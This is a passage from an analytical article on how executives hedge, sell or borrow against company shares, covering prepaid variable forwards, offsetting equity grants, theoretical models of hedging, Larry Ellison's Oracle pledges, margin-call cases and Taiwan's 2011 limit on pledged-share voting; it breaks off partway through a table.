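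The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that decision in September 2018. It held that the new dates created new contracts, because a bet on Monster's share price in September 2008 had become a bet on the price in early 2010. It also concluded that McKelvey had constructively sold the shares, because the number he would deliver under the new contracts was substantially fixed. The IRS's expert had used the standard option formula to estimate the chance that the price would end below the floor, in which case McKelvey would have to deliver every share. That chance was about 47% for each contract when he first signed, and after the extensions it was 85% for Bank of America and 87% for Morgan Stanley. Even if the price recovered to $31, just above both floors, he would still deliver more than 99% of the shares.

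Lanpher and Haun object that the written terms still allowed for anything from 5.4m to 6.5m shares, and that a taxpayer had no fair warning that a court would look at probabilities. The complaint about warning has some merit, because the judges named no threshold. An owner cannot tell whether a 70% probability would be too high, and a contract with the same wording may now be taxable or not depending on the share price when she signs. But the Senate committee had already suggested that regulations might consider the length of the contract and the volatility of the share, which are both inputs to the formula the expert used. An owner who already has the cash and is 85% certain to deliver every share has kept very little of what a seller gives up.

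The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which went back to the Tax Court to settle the remaining gain. In November 2023 the court took the $193.6m advance and subtracted the $11.7m he had paid for the extensions and the $110.2m he still owed, leaving a short-term gain of $71.7m. The two sides had already agreed on a long-term gain of $102.4m from the constructive sale.

At the top federal rates of 2008, 35% on short-term gains and 15% on long-term ones, the tax on both would be about $40m. The forwards brought in roughly $141m after tax and the extension fees, but before interest and any other deductions. Had he settled on time, he would have kept about $165m, so the attempt to avoid tax cost about $24m. An outright sale in September 2007 would have left about $185m. The hedge still saved him a large sum, because unhedged shares would have been worth $88m by the time the estate delivered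 them.

The Tax Adviser recommends that owners who extend a contract set the floor and cap to suit the current share price. Changing the terms can bring other dangers. Jerry Moyes, a founder of the trucking company Swift, and his wife Vickie received about $438m from Citibank under forwards they signed in October 2013 and extended repeatedly until 2019. Failla recounts that in August 2019 they wanted later dates and higher floors and caps without paying cash. The bank agreed on condition that it could seize all the pledged shares if the price, then $32.25, reached $39.70. Within three weeks the shares closed at $37.21, and the bank wanted $18m to raise that limit by one dollar. The Moyeses faced this demand because their shares had risen, although lenders against shares usually demand money after a fall.

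### What followed insiders' forwards

Current corporate insiders also use prepaid variable forwards. *Chechele v. Sperling*, an appeal decided in 2014, concerned five of these contracts, which John and Peter Sperling signed in 2006 and 2007 on shares of Apollo. Nobody disputed that the Sperlings were Apollo insiders.

Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung (2007), in *An Analysis of Insiders' Use of Prepaid Variable Forward Transactions*, studied company performance before and after such contracts to infer what the insiders knew when they signed. The average contract covered 30% of the insider's wealth in the company, or $22m, far more than a typical open-market sale. If its terms resembled those of the $40 example, signing the average contract immediately cut the insider's exposure to the share price by about a quarter.

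Executives systematically signed the contracts after strong performance and before weaker performance. Posner, in *New research suggests possible opportunistic use of prepaid variable forward contracts*, reports that the research firm Gradient Analytics found a similar pattern, with shares falling about 8% more than those of similar companies after executives signed. This finding does not independently support the shortfall of 8 or 9 points that Bettis and colleagues found, because Carr Bettis, who was Gradient's chairman, worked on both studies, and they probably used much the same records.

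As with collars, insiders may simply have been diversifying after a rise in the share price, which then partly reversed. A rise also gives them a larger gain to shelter from tax. The bank may push the price down slightly when it sells borrowed shares to offset its own risk, but that pressure should appear around the time of signing and cannot reduce the company's profits. An unexpected fall in profits is therefore stronger evidence of inside knowledge than a fall in the share price.

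The size of the contracts is weak evidence, since a bank is unlikely to negotiate a private contract over a small holding. Their dates could be more useful, because an insider who committed months ahead, or was only replacing a contract about to expire, had less chance to time the hedge around bad news. The cap is harder to interpret. An insider who expects the share price to fall loses little by accepting a low cap in return for a larger advance, but one who simply wants as much cash as possible might accept the same terms.

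## Selling other shares to offset a new grant

Collars, swaps and forwards all need a bank, but an executive who already owns shares in her company can offset a new grant by selling some of them.

Suppose an executive owns 30,000 free shares, which she can sell at any time, and the share price is $50. The company grants her 10,000 restricted shares that vest in three years. If she keeps everything, a $1 fall in the share price costs her $40,000, up from $30,000 before the grant. If she sells 10,000 free shares, the same fall costs her $30,000 again. The board wanted her to have more at stake in the share price, but the sale returns her stake to its earlier level and gives her $500,000 in cash before tax.

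The sale doesn't protect her from forfeiture. Before the grant she could resign and keep all her shares, but now she would lose 10,000 of them if she resigned. The table shows the results if she does the same with three yearly grants while the price stays at $50.

| Grants so far | Restricted shares | Free shares | Cost of a $1 fall | Loss if she forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30,000 | $30,000 | nothing |
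| One | 10,000 | 20,000 | $30,000 | $0.5m |
| Two | 20,000 | 10,000 | $30,000 | $1.0m |
| Three | 30,000 | 0 | $30,000 | $1.5m |

Each offset grant leaves her exposure to the share price unchanged but increases the number of shares she could forfeit. After the third grant she has no free shares left, so she can offset a fourth only if an earlier one vests. If the first grant vests when the fourth arrives, she can sell the 10,000 vested shares and stay at 30,000, all of them restricted.

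A newly appointed executive who owns no free shares cannot offset anything. Ownership guidelines, which require executives to hold a minimum amount of stock, can also stop an executive who does own free shares. Van Bekkum and Zhang report that companies typically justify these guidelines in proxy statements as a way to prevent sales after equity grants. If the minimum were 20,000 free shares, she could offset one grant but not two. A guideline that counted restricted shares towards the minimum would not stop her, because the newly granted shares would replace the ones she sold. Some boards were probably trying to solve a different problem, since *Performance Consequences of Mandatory Increases in Executive Stock Ownership* finds that companies which adopted minimum holdings had low managerial ownership beforehand, so their executives had few shares to sell.

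An executive can offset a grant of options by selling fewer shares than the options cover. If an option gains 60 cents when the share gains a dollar, she offsets 10,000 options by selling 6,000 shares. That ratio rises with the share price, so if the price goes up, she has to sell more shares to keep the grant fully offset.

### What executives did with their grants

The early evidence comes from American executives between 1992 and 1995. *Taking Stock* (Ofek and Yermack, 2000) found that equity pay increased the incentives of managers who owned few shares, but that managers who owned many cancelled much of its effect by selling shares they already had. Both groups sold nearly all the shares they acquired by exercising options. The working-paper version, *Does Equity-Based Compensation Increase Managers' Ownership?* (Ofek and Yermack, 1997), adds some evidence that executives sold more as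 their options gained value, as expected from the rising ratio. Fang, Tang and Veeren (2024) note that these comparisons of yearly totals don't show when in the year the executives sold, so some sales may have come before the grant.

Kim and Pukthuanthong (2006), in *IPO Firm Executives, Compensation, and Selling*, looked for the same pattern at 236 companies that went public between 1992 and 2002 and did not find it. In the year after listing, executives sold an average of 21% of the shares they would otherwise have held. The number they sold depended on how many shares they owned and how many options they exercised, but had no significant relation to new grants of options or restricted stock. They seem to have been reducing a large holding in one company, regardless of that year's grants.

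Colonnello and colleagues repeated Ofek and Yermack's test on a much larger scale. They used 169,776 annual records, each for one of the highest-paid executives at 3,632 American companies. They estimated how the number of shares an executive owned changed in a year when she received a grant, after accounting for the company's share return and for differences between companies and years. For restricted stock, they kept only executives who already owned at least as many shares as the grant contained, because others could not have offset it in full.

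The paper counts restricted shares as shares owned. An executive who receives 1,000 of them and sells nothing should therefore own 1,000 more at the end of the year, while one who offsets the grant completely should own no more than before. (The paper's benchmark for a complete offset is minus 1,000, which does not fit this count.) On average, executives owned 202 to 211 more shares for every 1,000 granted, which suggests that they offset about four-fifths of the grant.

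| For every 1,000 | If she sells nothing | If she offsets it all | Estimated change in shares owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| restricted shares granted | +1,000 | 0 | +202 to +211 |
| options exercised | +1,000 | 0 | +50 to +59 |
| options granted | 0 | about −600 | +51 to +69 |

Executives did not offset new options in this test, which contradicts Ofek and Yermack's result for managers with large holdings. The contradiction may be weaker than it looks, because the results were mixed when Colonnello and colleagues measured net sales instead of holdings. For every 1,000 options, executives sold 175 more shares in one version of the test and 154 fewer in a stricter version. Behaviour also varied with the market. Executives added to their holdings when they received options between 1997 and 2000, but reduced them by about 200 shares per 1,000 options in 2009 and 2020.

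The result for restricted stock is steadier but hard to interpret. If an executive receives 10,000 restricted shares every year and sells 10,000 old ones as they vest, her holdings don't change. The test counts this as a complete offset, although she may never have thought about the new grant. A further test by Colonnello and colleagues, which counted only vested shares, suggests that this is much of what happened. If executives had sold old shares to match new grants, their vested holdings should have fallen by up to 1,000 for every 1,000 restricted shares granted. Instead, they rose by 43 in one version of the test and fell by 14 in the other, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers interpret this as a sign of even stronger offsetting. It fits better with executives selling about as many shares as vest each year, although the vested count is unreliable because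 companies report total and unvested holdings at different dates.

The measurement may also exaggerate the offset. Colonnello and colleagues had to estimate the size of many grants from their value and the year-end share price. Random errors in those estimates bias the measured number of shares kept towards zero, which looks like selling. Many recent awards are promises to deliver shares at vesting, and a count of shares owned may leave them out until then. The year-by-year estimates are consistent with this concern. Executives kept more than 400 of every 1,000 restricted shares up to 2004, although those estimates are imprecise, and about 200 from 2005.

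On this reading, executives limit how much their grants accumulate rather than cancelling each one when they receive it. The average chief executive's stake still rose from 0.33% of the company at appointment to 1.22% after ten years. But in the eighth year, for example, sales left chief executives with about 11% less exposure than if they had sold nothing that year. The difference was worth $14.4m on average, more than ten times their salary and bonus.

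Colonnello and colleagues found little evidence that executives make these sales to diversify, which is the obvious motive. If they did, those with the most wealth tied up in the company should sell the most, but moving from a small stake to a fairly large one (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) raised sales by only 12 shares for every 1,000 restricted shares granted. Chief executives kept about 180 shares per 1,000 granted, while other executives kept about 90. Those who owned more than 1% of the company kept about 330, although this group probably includes many founders who want to stay in control. Only age fit the diversification motive. A 60-year-old sold about 100 more shares per 1,000 than a 40-year-old, a large difference given that the average executive keeps only 200. None of these measures includes an executive's wealth outside the company, so the evidence against diversification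 is also weak.

It is also unclear whether the sales hurt shareholders. *Managerial ownership dynamics and firm value* reports that managers' stakes in American companies fell on average in every year from 1988 to 2003, and finds no evidence that large cuts in those stakes lowered company value. But managers were more likely to make large cuts when their companies were doing well, which makes any harm hard to detect.

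### A board that expects hedging

A board that knows its executives will sell or hedge can grant them more to begin with. Colonnello and colleagues leave open whether boards do this, but boards had reason to by the late 2000s. Dye and Sridhar cite a press count of 107 companies that reported hedging by executives in 2009, up from 48 in 2007. They analyse a board that sets an executive's pay knowing that she will then go to an investment bank, where she can swap part of her performance pay for a fixed sum or buy a security that tends to gain when the company's results are poor. They distinguish the stated incentive, the share of the company's performance written into her contract, from the effective incentive, the share she keeps after hedging. In their analysis, the board raises the stated incentive because it expects her to hedge.

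A numerical example shows how this works with a swap. It uses formulas from a closely related model in *Implications of Executive Hedge Markets for Firm Value Maximization* (Çelen and Özertürk, 2006). The percentages are far larger than real executives' stakes, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Let e be the executive's effort, between 0 and 1. Effort adds $100m × e to the company's value and costs her the equivalent of $50m × e². If she keeps a fraction k of the company's value, she chooses e = k, because beyond that point extra effort costs her more than she gets back. Bearing the risk of that fraction costs her a further $75m × k². The combined gain to her and the owners is therefore

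$100m × k − $125m × k²,

which is highest at k = 40%, where it equals $20m. Without hedging, the board grants her 40%.

Now suppose she can swap part of a grant g with a bank that knows both the grant and the size of the swap. The bank foresees that she will work less hard and pays her less for the swapped part, so she bears the cost of her weaker effort on that part as well as on the part she keeps. She therefore chooses k to maximise $100m × g × k − $125m × k², which gives k = 0.4g, so she keeps 40% of whatever the board grants.

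If the board overlooks this and grants 40%, she keeps only 16% and the combined gain falls to $12.8m. If the board expects it and grants 100%, she swaps 60%, keeps 40%, and works as hard as she would have without the bank, so the gain is $20m again.

The larger grant does not leave the executive better off, because in the model the board cuts her fixed pay until the contract is worth no more to her than her alternatives. If the company would be worth nothing without her effort, she receives $4m of fixed pay with a 40% grant and pays the company $20m with a 100% grant. Real boards can rarely charge an executive for her shares. If fixed pay cannot fall far enough, the extra shares cost the owners money.

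The bank's fee is another cost. Dye and Sridhar find that when hedging is allowed, the stated incentive is no lower than it would be without a bank, and the effective incentive is no higher. A board that anticipates hedging perfectly may therefore still choose to leave its executive with a weaker incentive, because the owners have to raise her pay to cover the bank's fee.

These models also leave out forfeiture. An executive with a 40% grant and no hedge loses 40% of the company's value if the board cancels her award. With a 100% grant and a 60% swap, she has the same price exposure but loses two and a half times as much on cancellation, and she still owes the bank the 60% she swapped. A board that raises grants to make up for hedging also strengthens its threat to cancel them, perhaps without intending to.

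Some evidence suggests that boards respond to what executives do with their shares. According to research by Brian Cadman, described in Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Sell*, companies do not fully replace the shares executives have sold, but they do raise the proportion of equity in later pay. These boards are reacting to past sales, which is easier than predicting future ones. Çelen and Özertürk observe that equity pay and hedging grew together in America in the 1990s, as they would if boards expected hedging and allowed for it when setting pay. But tax and accounting rules favoured options in the same years, and could explain the growth in equity pay instead.

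### Who has to see the hedge

In the numerical case, the board only has to predict the swap, not see it. But the bank has to know about every swap the executive makes, because otherwise it couldn't tell how hard she will work or what her shares are worth. Çelen and Özertürk call a swap exclusive if the contract can stop her from making other swaps elsewhere.

Suppose instead that she can deal with several banks, and none of them can see her trades with the others. A bank that paid a price based on 40% effort would lose money, because she would take the cash and then swap her remaining shares with a competitor, so every bank offers only what the shares would be worth if she made no effort. Even at that price, she swaps the whole grant and makes no effort. If she kept 40%, her effort would add $16m to the value of her shares, but the effort would cost her $8m and the risk $12m, leaving her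 $4m worse off than if she had swapped everything. A larger grant would not help, because she would swap that too.

This result depends on how much she dislikes risk. If the risk of holding a fraction k cost her $25m × k² instead of $75m × k², keeping 40% would leave her $4m better off, and she would not swap anything at that price. Secret swaps therefore destroy the incentive if risk costs her more than her effort earns, and otherwise leave it intact.

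An ordinary sale of free shares is more like a secret swap than an exclusive one. The buyer pays the market price and usually does not know that the seller is an executive, so the price does not fall to reflect her weaker incentive. But unlike the theoretical swaps, these sales are limited because she cannot sell her unvested shares. In the earlier example, she still had 30,000 shares at stake after offsetting three grants.

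A board can also try to monitor the executive. Çelen and Özertürk describe a model by Bisin and co-authors in which owners prevent a manager from hedging by paying to monitor her portfolio. Public disclosure could make monitoring cheaper.

### Hedging the market but not the company

An executive who hedges with a share index is still exposed to the risk specific to her company, which is the risk she can most influence. Suppose she owns $5.0m of shares that normally move one for one with the market, and takes a $5.0m position that gains when a share index falls. If the index falls by 20% and her shares by 30%, she loses $1.5m on the shares and gains $1.0m on the hedge. Her net loss of $0.5m comes from her company's performance relative to the market. Schizer argued that such a hedge is a bet on her company beating the market and may even strengthen her motivation.

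Çelen and Özertürk point out that Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Incentive Compensation When Executives Can Hedge the Market*, and Acharya and Bisin (2009), in *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value*, both assume that an executive can trade the market index but cannot hedge risks specific to her company. The board then has less need to strip market movements out of her pay, because she can hedge them herself. But this hedging can harm the company, because she may reject a good project with company-specific risks in favour of a worse one whose risks follow the market and can be hedged.

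Çelen and Özertürk go further and give the executive a security that tracks part of the company's own risk but does not depend on her effort. If its correlation with that risk is 0.7, hedging with it removes about half the variance. This lowers the cost of bearing risk in the numerical case from $75m × k² to $37.5m × k² and raises the best grant from 40% to about 57%.

| What she can do | Board grants | She keeps | Combined gain |
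|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | $20.0m |
| One swap, which the board overlooks | 40% | 16% | $12.8m |
| One swap, which the board expects | 100% | 40% | $20.0m |
| Several secret swaps | any share | 0% | nothing |
| A security with a correlation of 0.7 | 57% | 57% | $28.6m |

The last row holds even if she can also make secret swaps, because once the security has removed enough of the risk, keeping the rest of her shares is worth more to her than swapping them at the zero-effort price. With these numbers, that requires a correlation of at least about 0.58. Below that, she ignores the security and swaps everything, and Çelen and Özertürk conclude that the board should then forbid all hedging.

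Such a security may also discourage executives from reducing the company's risk at the owners' expense. An executive who cannot hedge may do this to protect her own wealth, for instance through a pointless merger. In the model, a hedge that removes half the variance also halves her personal gain from reducing the company's risk. The 2001 study of collars by Bettis and colleagues found that share prices became more volatile after insiders hedged, which would fit managers taking more risk, but their larger study did not confirm this.

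Dye and Sridhar reach a similar view of the two instruments. Within a range of moderate prices, the company in their model is worth more when swaps are expensive and performance-linked securities are cheap. The two papers' conclusions about hedging therefore differ less than their treatment of swaps suggests. They differ mainly because Dye and Sridhar assume that the bank knows the executive's contract and prices the swap accordingly, while Çelen and Özertürk also consider banks that cannot see one another's deals.

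Both papers also consider a company that forbids its executive to hedge and instead builds the useful security into her pay. In Çelen and Özertürk's model, this works at least as well as letting her trade, and it works better when swaps are secret and the available securities are poor. Dye and Sridhar find that it is also better whenever the bank charges more than a fair price for either instrument. But they note that an executive may know better than her board which securities track the company's risk. The board may then do better to let her choose the hedge, even though she may also use the bank to weaken her own incentives.

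## Loans against shares at Oracle, and margin calls at other companies

Oracle forbids all its employees and directors to hedge its shares, but it lets its founder, Larry Ellison, borrow against his. Ellison, who is executive chair and chief technology officer, owned 1.16bn Oracle shares in September 2026, or 38.2% of the company. Ehsan (2026), in *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock*, reports that Ellison had pledged 413m of them as collateral for personal loans, 67m more than a year earlier. That is about 36% of his holding and almost 14% of the company.

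Under the policy in Oracle's annual proxy statement (Oracle, 2025), directors, executive officers and their close families may not pledge Oracle shares or keep them in a margin account, a brokerage account in which the customer borrows against the securities it holds. Ellison may pledge shares but may not use a margin account. The only other exception is for pledges already in place at a company that Oracle buys. In 2025 Ellison was the only director or executive officer who had pledged Oracle shares, and a board committee reviewed his pledges every quarter.

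Ellison needed cash because he was helping his son David's company, Paramount Skydance, buy Warner Bros. Discovery. According to Business Standard, he announced in September 2026 that he would sell up to $7.5bn of Oracle stock, then quickly cancelled the plan. He borrowed more instead. Dagens PS's *Pappa Ellison lånade miljarder så sonen kunde köpa Warner Bros* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists the lenders as Citigroup, HSBC, JPMorgan, UBS and BNP Paribas.

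The amount Ellison owes is not public. His 413m pledged shares were worth $56.6bn at the late-September price of $137.10. Private bankers told the *Journal* that a loan against an easily traded share is usually about half its value, but that a holding as concentrated as Ellison's might support 30% or less. At 30% to 50%, he could borrow $17bn to $28bn. He may owe less than that, because a disclosed pledge can reflect what the owner could borrow rather than what he has borrowed, as Oninvest points out.

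The number of pledged shares is also a poor guide to how much the debt has grown. Oracle's share price reached $345 in September 2025, according to JawaPos' *Saham Oracle Anjlok Akibat Belanja AI* (2026). At that price, the 346m shares Larry Ellison had then pledged were worth $119bn. A year later he had pledged 19% more shares, but their total value was less than half as much. Some of the extra shares may have replaced lost collateral instead of supporting new loans.

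### A $30m loan on shares worth $100m

Suppose an executive owns 2m vested shares worth $50 each, or $100m in total, and pledges them all as collateral for a $30m loan. She keeps the voting rights and normally the dividends, but the lender may sell the shares if she breaks the terms of the loan. One term limits the debt to half the value of the shares.

At $30 a share, the collateral is worth $60m and the debt is at the limit. If the price falls further, the lender can make a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral or repayment. If the price drops to $25 before she can react, the collateral is worth $50m and supports only $25m of debt. She can repay $5m in cash, pledge another $10m of shares, or sell $10m of the pledged shares and use the proceeds to repay the lender. The sale has to be twice as large as the cash repayment because it reduces the collateral as well as the debt.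 In general, the sale must raise 2D − C, where D is the debt and C is the value of the collateral before the sale.

After the sale she has 1.6m shares worth $40m and owes $20m, again exactly at the limit. If the price then falls to $20, she must sell another 400,000 shares. When a large shareholder has to sell, the sales can push the price down and cause the next margin call.

A forced sale can also turn a temporary fall in the share price into a lasting loss. If the price returns to $50 after the first sale, her shares are worth $60m more than her debt. If she had met the call with $5m in cash instead, she would be $10m better off, even after subtracting that cash.

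### With and without recourse

Lenders make margin calls to keep the debt safely below the value of the collateral. Margin calls can fail to do this if the share price collapses overnight or the holding is too large to sell quickly. Suppose the shares fall to $20m before the lender has sold any. If the lender has recourse, meaning a right to claim her other assets, she hands over the shares and still owes $10m. Without recourse, she can hand over the shares and owe nothing more.

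The table shows her wealth in shares and cash after she settles the loan. It assumes she kept the $30m she borrowed and leaves out interest and earlier margin calls.

| Value of the shares | No loan | Loan with recourse | Loan without recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150m | $150m | $150m | $150m |
| $60m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| $20m | $20m | $20m | $30m |

With recourse, the borrowed cash and the debt cancel out, so she is left with V, the value of the shares. Without recourse she is left with

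V + max($30m − V, 0).

The second term is the payoff of a put option on all 2m shares with a strike price of $15. The lender has in effect sold her that put and will charge for it through a higher interest rate or a smaller loan.

An executive who pledges shares with recourse therefore remains exposed to their price, and a $1 fall costs her $2m with or without the loan. A non-recourse loan gives her a put, because she can surrender the shares instead of repaying, but this is a very weak hedge at first if the loan is small compared with the collateral. With a three-year loan, the put initially removes only about 1% of her exposure, against about 88% for the earlier prepaid variable forward on the same assumptions. If her shares have fallen to $25m with a year left, however, the put removes more than half of her remaining exposure. She then has little to lose if a risky project fails, and could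 gain a lot if it raises the share price. A lender that can make margin calls will usually have sold the shares before then.

A lender with recourse can also collect no more than the borrower's other assets are worth. If the executive had spent the $30m and owned nothing else, the lender could not collect the missing $10m. A recourse loan would then protect her much as a non-recourse one would, although she would have to go through bankruptcy.

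The threat of a forced sale gives her incentives that the board did not choose. When the price is near $30, a small fall could cost her shares she wants to keep, so she may reject risky projects that would be good for the other shareholders. Or she may try to hold the price up with share buybacks or flattering accounts. (A Taiwanese law that limits the votes of pledged shares has allowed economists to test some of these effects.)

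### What the Oracle board relies on

Oracle gives several reasons for considering Ellison's pledges safe. They secure term loans, which have a fixed repayment date, and he does not use them to hedge. The board also believes he could repay the loans without touching the pledged shares. This suggests the banks have recourse to his other assets, since otherwise his ability to repay would matter less, but Oracle doesn't say whether they do. Recourse matters because Oracle's hedging ban covers any transaction that has the effect of offsetting a fall in its shares, and a non-recourse loan has that effect once the shares are worth less than the debt. A term loan may also allow margin calls, so the absence of a margin account is only partly reassuring.

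Ellison still loses money when Oracle's shares fall. Bloomberg's *Oracle Drop Pressures Ellison After Warner Bros. Backstop Pledge* (2025) put his loss at $24.9bn on one day in December 2025, when the shares dropped 11%.

His ability to repay has become harder to judge, because more of his other assets now also support debts. Ehsan and Dagens PS between them list reported pledges of shares in Tesla, SpaceX and Skydance, the merged media company. By late October 2026, Skydance's shares were 41% below the price at which it had sold new stock to finance the deal. Jawad Hussain, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, warned that Paramount and Oracle could get into trouble together, since both ultimately depend on the same family fortune. According to newmoney's *Χόλιγουντ*, a Greek summary of a *Financial Times* article, that fortune had fallen to about $150bn, less than half its peak the year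 before.

Oracle's shares continued to fall, and in November they reached $102, their lowest price since January 2024. They opened at $110.77 on 1 December, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Corporation $ORCL Stock*. At that price, the pledged shares were worth $45.7bn, almost $11bn less than in late September. But Ellison also had about 745m unpledged shares, worth more than $80bn, so he could meet a demand from the banks for more collateral much more easily than an executive who had already pledged everything.

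### Why lenders don't want unvested shares

Unvested shares are poor collateral. The executive may forfeit them, the terms of her award usually forbid her to pledge them, and a lender could not sell them after a margin call. Companies are also more likely to cancel awards after something has gone badly wrong, so the lender could lose its collateral just when the share price had fallen.

If a lender nevertheless gave her $3m without recourse against an unvested award worth $10m, she could resign the next day and keep the $3m, and the lender would get nothing. Forfeiture would cost her $7m instead of $10m, whatever happened to the share price. Unlike a collar, this loan would insure her against losing the award itself. Lenders have good reason to refuse it, because she decides whether to resign and her conduct largely determines whether the company cancels the award. If the lender had recourse,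 she would still owe the $3m after resigning, so forfeiture would cost her the full $10m.

### McClendon in 2008 and Stiller in 2012

Aubrey McClendon, the co-founder and chief executive of the American gas producer Chesapeake Energy, borrowed to buy more of the company's shares, which increased his exposure to their price. The shares traded above $60 in early July 2008, then fell steeply as gas prices dropped and the financial crisis spread. Between 8 and 10 October, McClendon sold about 31.5m shares, roughly 94% of his holding, to meet margin calls. He received about $569m, or $18 a share, and called the sales involuntary.

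McClendon, Chesapeake's chief executive, now owned hardly any of its shares. At the end of the year the board gave him a new five-year contract with a $75m bonus, which went towards his personal share of the cost of drilling the company's wells. He would have to repay part of the bonus if he left early. The company also paid him $12.1m for his collection of antique maps, which he agreed to buy back in a 2011 settlement after shareholders sued. The board had in effect replaced some of his lost price exposure with forfeiture exposure, at the shareholders' expense. Such rescues also make pledging less frightening for other executives, who may expect their own boards to help them after a margin call.

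The board of Green Mountain Coffee Roasters was stricter with Robert Stiller, the company's founder and chairman. On 2 May 2012 the company reported disappointing sales and cut its forecast, and the next day its shares lost almost half their value. On 7 May, when company rules barred insiders from trading, Stiller sold 5m shares, or 3.2% of the company, for $125.5m to meet a margin call. The board removed him as chairman the following day, though he remained a director. It also demoted its lead independent director, William Davis, who had also sold shares to meet a margin call.

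Companies bar insiders from trading at certain times to stop them from profiting from private information, but a lender may make a margin call during one of those periods. Stiller had to break either his loan agreement or his company's rules, unless he could find the money elsewhere. Oracle requires Ellison to get approval before he pledges shares, so it can check what he knows at that point, but it cannot control what he or the company will know on the day a bank wants to sell.

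Both men had large exposure to their companies' share prices until their lenders forced them to sell. McClendon's case is more worrying for incentives because he lost nearly all of his exposure in three days, during a crisis, while still running the company. These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often pledging ends in a forced sale.

### What companies disclose and how proxy advisers judge it

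The SEC has required American companies to disclose pledged shares since 2006. The annual proxy statement must give the number of shares pledged by each director, each nominee for director and each of the top executives whose pay it reports. It does not have to give the size of the loan, the name of the lender, the price that would trigger a margin call or whether the lender has recourse. Shareholders therefore can't tell from the disclosure how far the price must fall before an executive has to sell, or whether the loan works as a hedge. Executives don't have to report a pledge on Form 4 when they make it, because a pledge is not a sale.

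Public records held by American states can fill some of the gaps, because lenders register their claims on collateral there to rank ahead of other creditors. The *Journal* searched California's records, according to Dagens PS, and found that the banks that gave share numbers had claims on 87m of Ellison's Oracle shares in October 2026, up from about 30m a year earlier. The 87m shares were worth $11.4bn, so they might have supported a debt of $5.7bn at half their value or $3.4bn at 30%. These numbers leave out most of the 413m shares.

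Proxy advisers, which advise large investors on how to vote, go further than the law. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest of them, may recommend a vote against the directors who oversee pledging, or against the whole board, if insiders have pledged a significant amount of stock. ISS compares the pledge with the company's total shares, market value and trading volume, without setting a fixed limit. It also considers whether the company forbids new pledges, whether existing ones are shrinking, and whether pledged shares count towards the minimum holding the company requires. ISS is stricter about hedging, and considers any amount a failure of oversight.

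Ellison's pledges do badly on most of these tests. They cover almost 14% of Oracle's shares, they grew by 19% in a year, and the company's policy lets him make new ones. They do well only on the minimum holding, because he must hold 250,000 shares and has nearly 3,000 times that number unpledged.

Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, also judges pledges case by case. It considers factors such as how much of an executive's total wealth she has pledged, how volatile the share price is, and whether she bought the shares or received them as pay. Its view may soon carry less weight, because it plans to stop issuing a single standard set of voting recommendations in 2027.

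### The case for allowing it

For shareholders who care about incentives, a founder's other ways of raising cash are mostly worse than borrowing against his shares. If Ellison had gone ahead with the $7.5bn sale at $137.10, he would have sold about 55m shares and lost his exposure to them. A prepaid variable forward would have removed most of his exposure to the shares it covered. A loan with recourse leaves his exposure intact and, like a forward, postpones capital gains tax. A board that bans pledging may therefore push a founder into selling, which would weaken his incentives more than a loan would.

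The strength of this argument depends on the size of the debt. A founder who has borrowed a tenth of the value of her pledged shares, and has plenty of other assets, can survive a very large fall in the share price without selling, while one who has borrowed half may have to sell if the price drops sharply in a single week. Instead of banning pledges, boards could limit the ratio of debt to collateral and require that the loans be made with recourse.

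Borrowing also lets a founder keep her votes, which other shareholders may not like. Protos' *Larry Ellison overrode Oracle vote against his $131M payout* gives the results of an advisory vote on executive pay at Oracle's annual meeting in November 2026. About 71% of the votes other than Ellison's went against the pay packages, but his 1.16bn votes turned this into a 63.7% majority in favour. If he had sold the 413m shares instead of pledging them, and the buyers had voted like the other shareholders, the packages would still have passed, but with only about 51%.

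## Taiwan's limit on pledged shares as a test of what pledging does

Individual cases such as Oracle and Chesapeake don't show whether pledging usually harms a company's other shareholders. *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral* (Dou, Masulis and Zein, 2019) compares companies whose insiders pledge with companies whose insiders don't. It covers 840 Taiwanese companies from 2003 to 2013, nearly all the listed ones outside finance and utilities. At least one executive, director or large shareholder had pledged shares in about half of the 8,003 yearly records. The paper measures a company's value by Tobin's Q, which is the market value of its shares plus the book value of its debt, divided by its total assets. Tobin's Q averaged 1.28 with pledging and 1.46 without.

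This gap of about 12% is poor evidence of harm, because owners who pledge already differ from other owners. People borrow against their shares when they need money, and their companies are often short of money too. The Taiwanese companies whose shares were pledged had more debt and less cash than the others. In mainland China, the largest shareholders pledged more of their stock at the end of 2016 if the company was less profitable or had trouble raising finance. A falling share price can also cause pledging, since an owner who already has a loan may have to put up more shares to keep it. A fair test therefore needs owners who cut their pledges for a reason unrelated to their companies' prospects.

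### What the law changed in 2011

Taiwan's legislature supplied such a reason when it added a limit on pledged shares to Article 197-1 of the Company Act. Under the official English text published by the economics ministry (MOEA), a director of a public company who has pledged more than half of the shares she held when elected cannot vote the excess.

Suppose a director owned 30% of the company when she was elected and has pledged shares equal to 27% of the company. The limit is half of her holding, or 15%, so she loses the votes on the 12% she pledged beyond that and can still vote 18%. A rival with 12% of the company used to have two-fifths as many votes as she did, and now has two-thirds as many. She can recover all her votes by reducing her pledges to 15%.

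Shares a director buys after her election don't raise the limit. The law firm Lee and Li describes two later rulings by the ministry on what counts as pledged. The company checks its register the day before it stops recording share transfers ahead of a shareholders' meeting, and counts every share the director has pledged, whether as a director or as an ordinary shareholder. A director who repaid her loan just before that day and borrowed against her shares again afterwards would apparently keep all her votes.

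Under another article of the Act, a director of a Taiwanese public company automatically loses her seat if she transfers more than half of the shares she held at election. A forced sale by a lender would presumably count as a transfer, which makes margin calls unusually dangerous for Taiwanese directors.

The change came as a surprise. When legislators first debated the change on 8 June 2011, the press expected it to fail because the economics ministry opposed it. Legislators passed it on 25 October, which gave owners less than five months to prepare.

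### The companies that had to respond

Dou and colleagues concentrated on 44 companies whose controlling shareholder had pledged more than half of her shares by the end of May 2011. In 22 of them she also had a strong rival, meaning another shareholder who would have more than half as many votes as she did if she kept her pledges and lost the votes on the shares pledged beyond half.

| Controlling shareholder in May 2011 | Companies | Average share of holding pledged, 2009–10 | Average share pledged, 2011–12 |
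|---|---|---|---|
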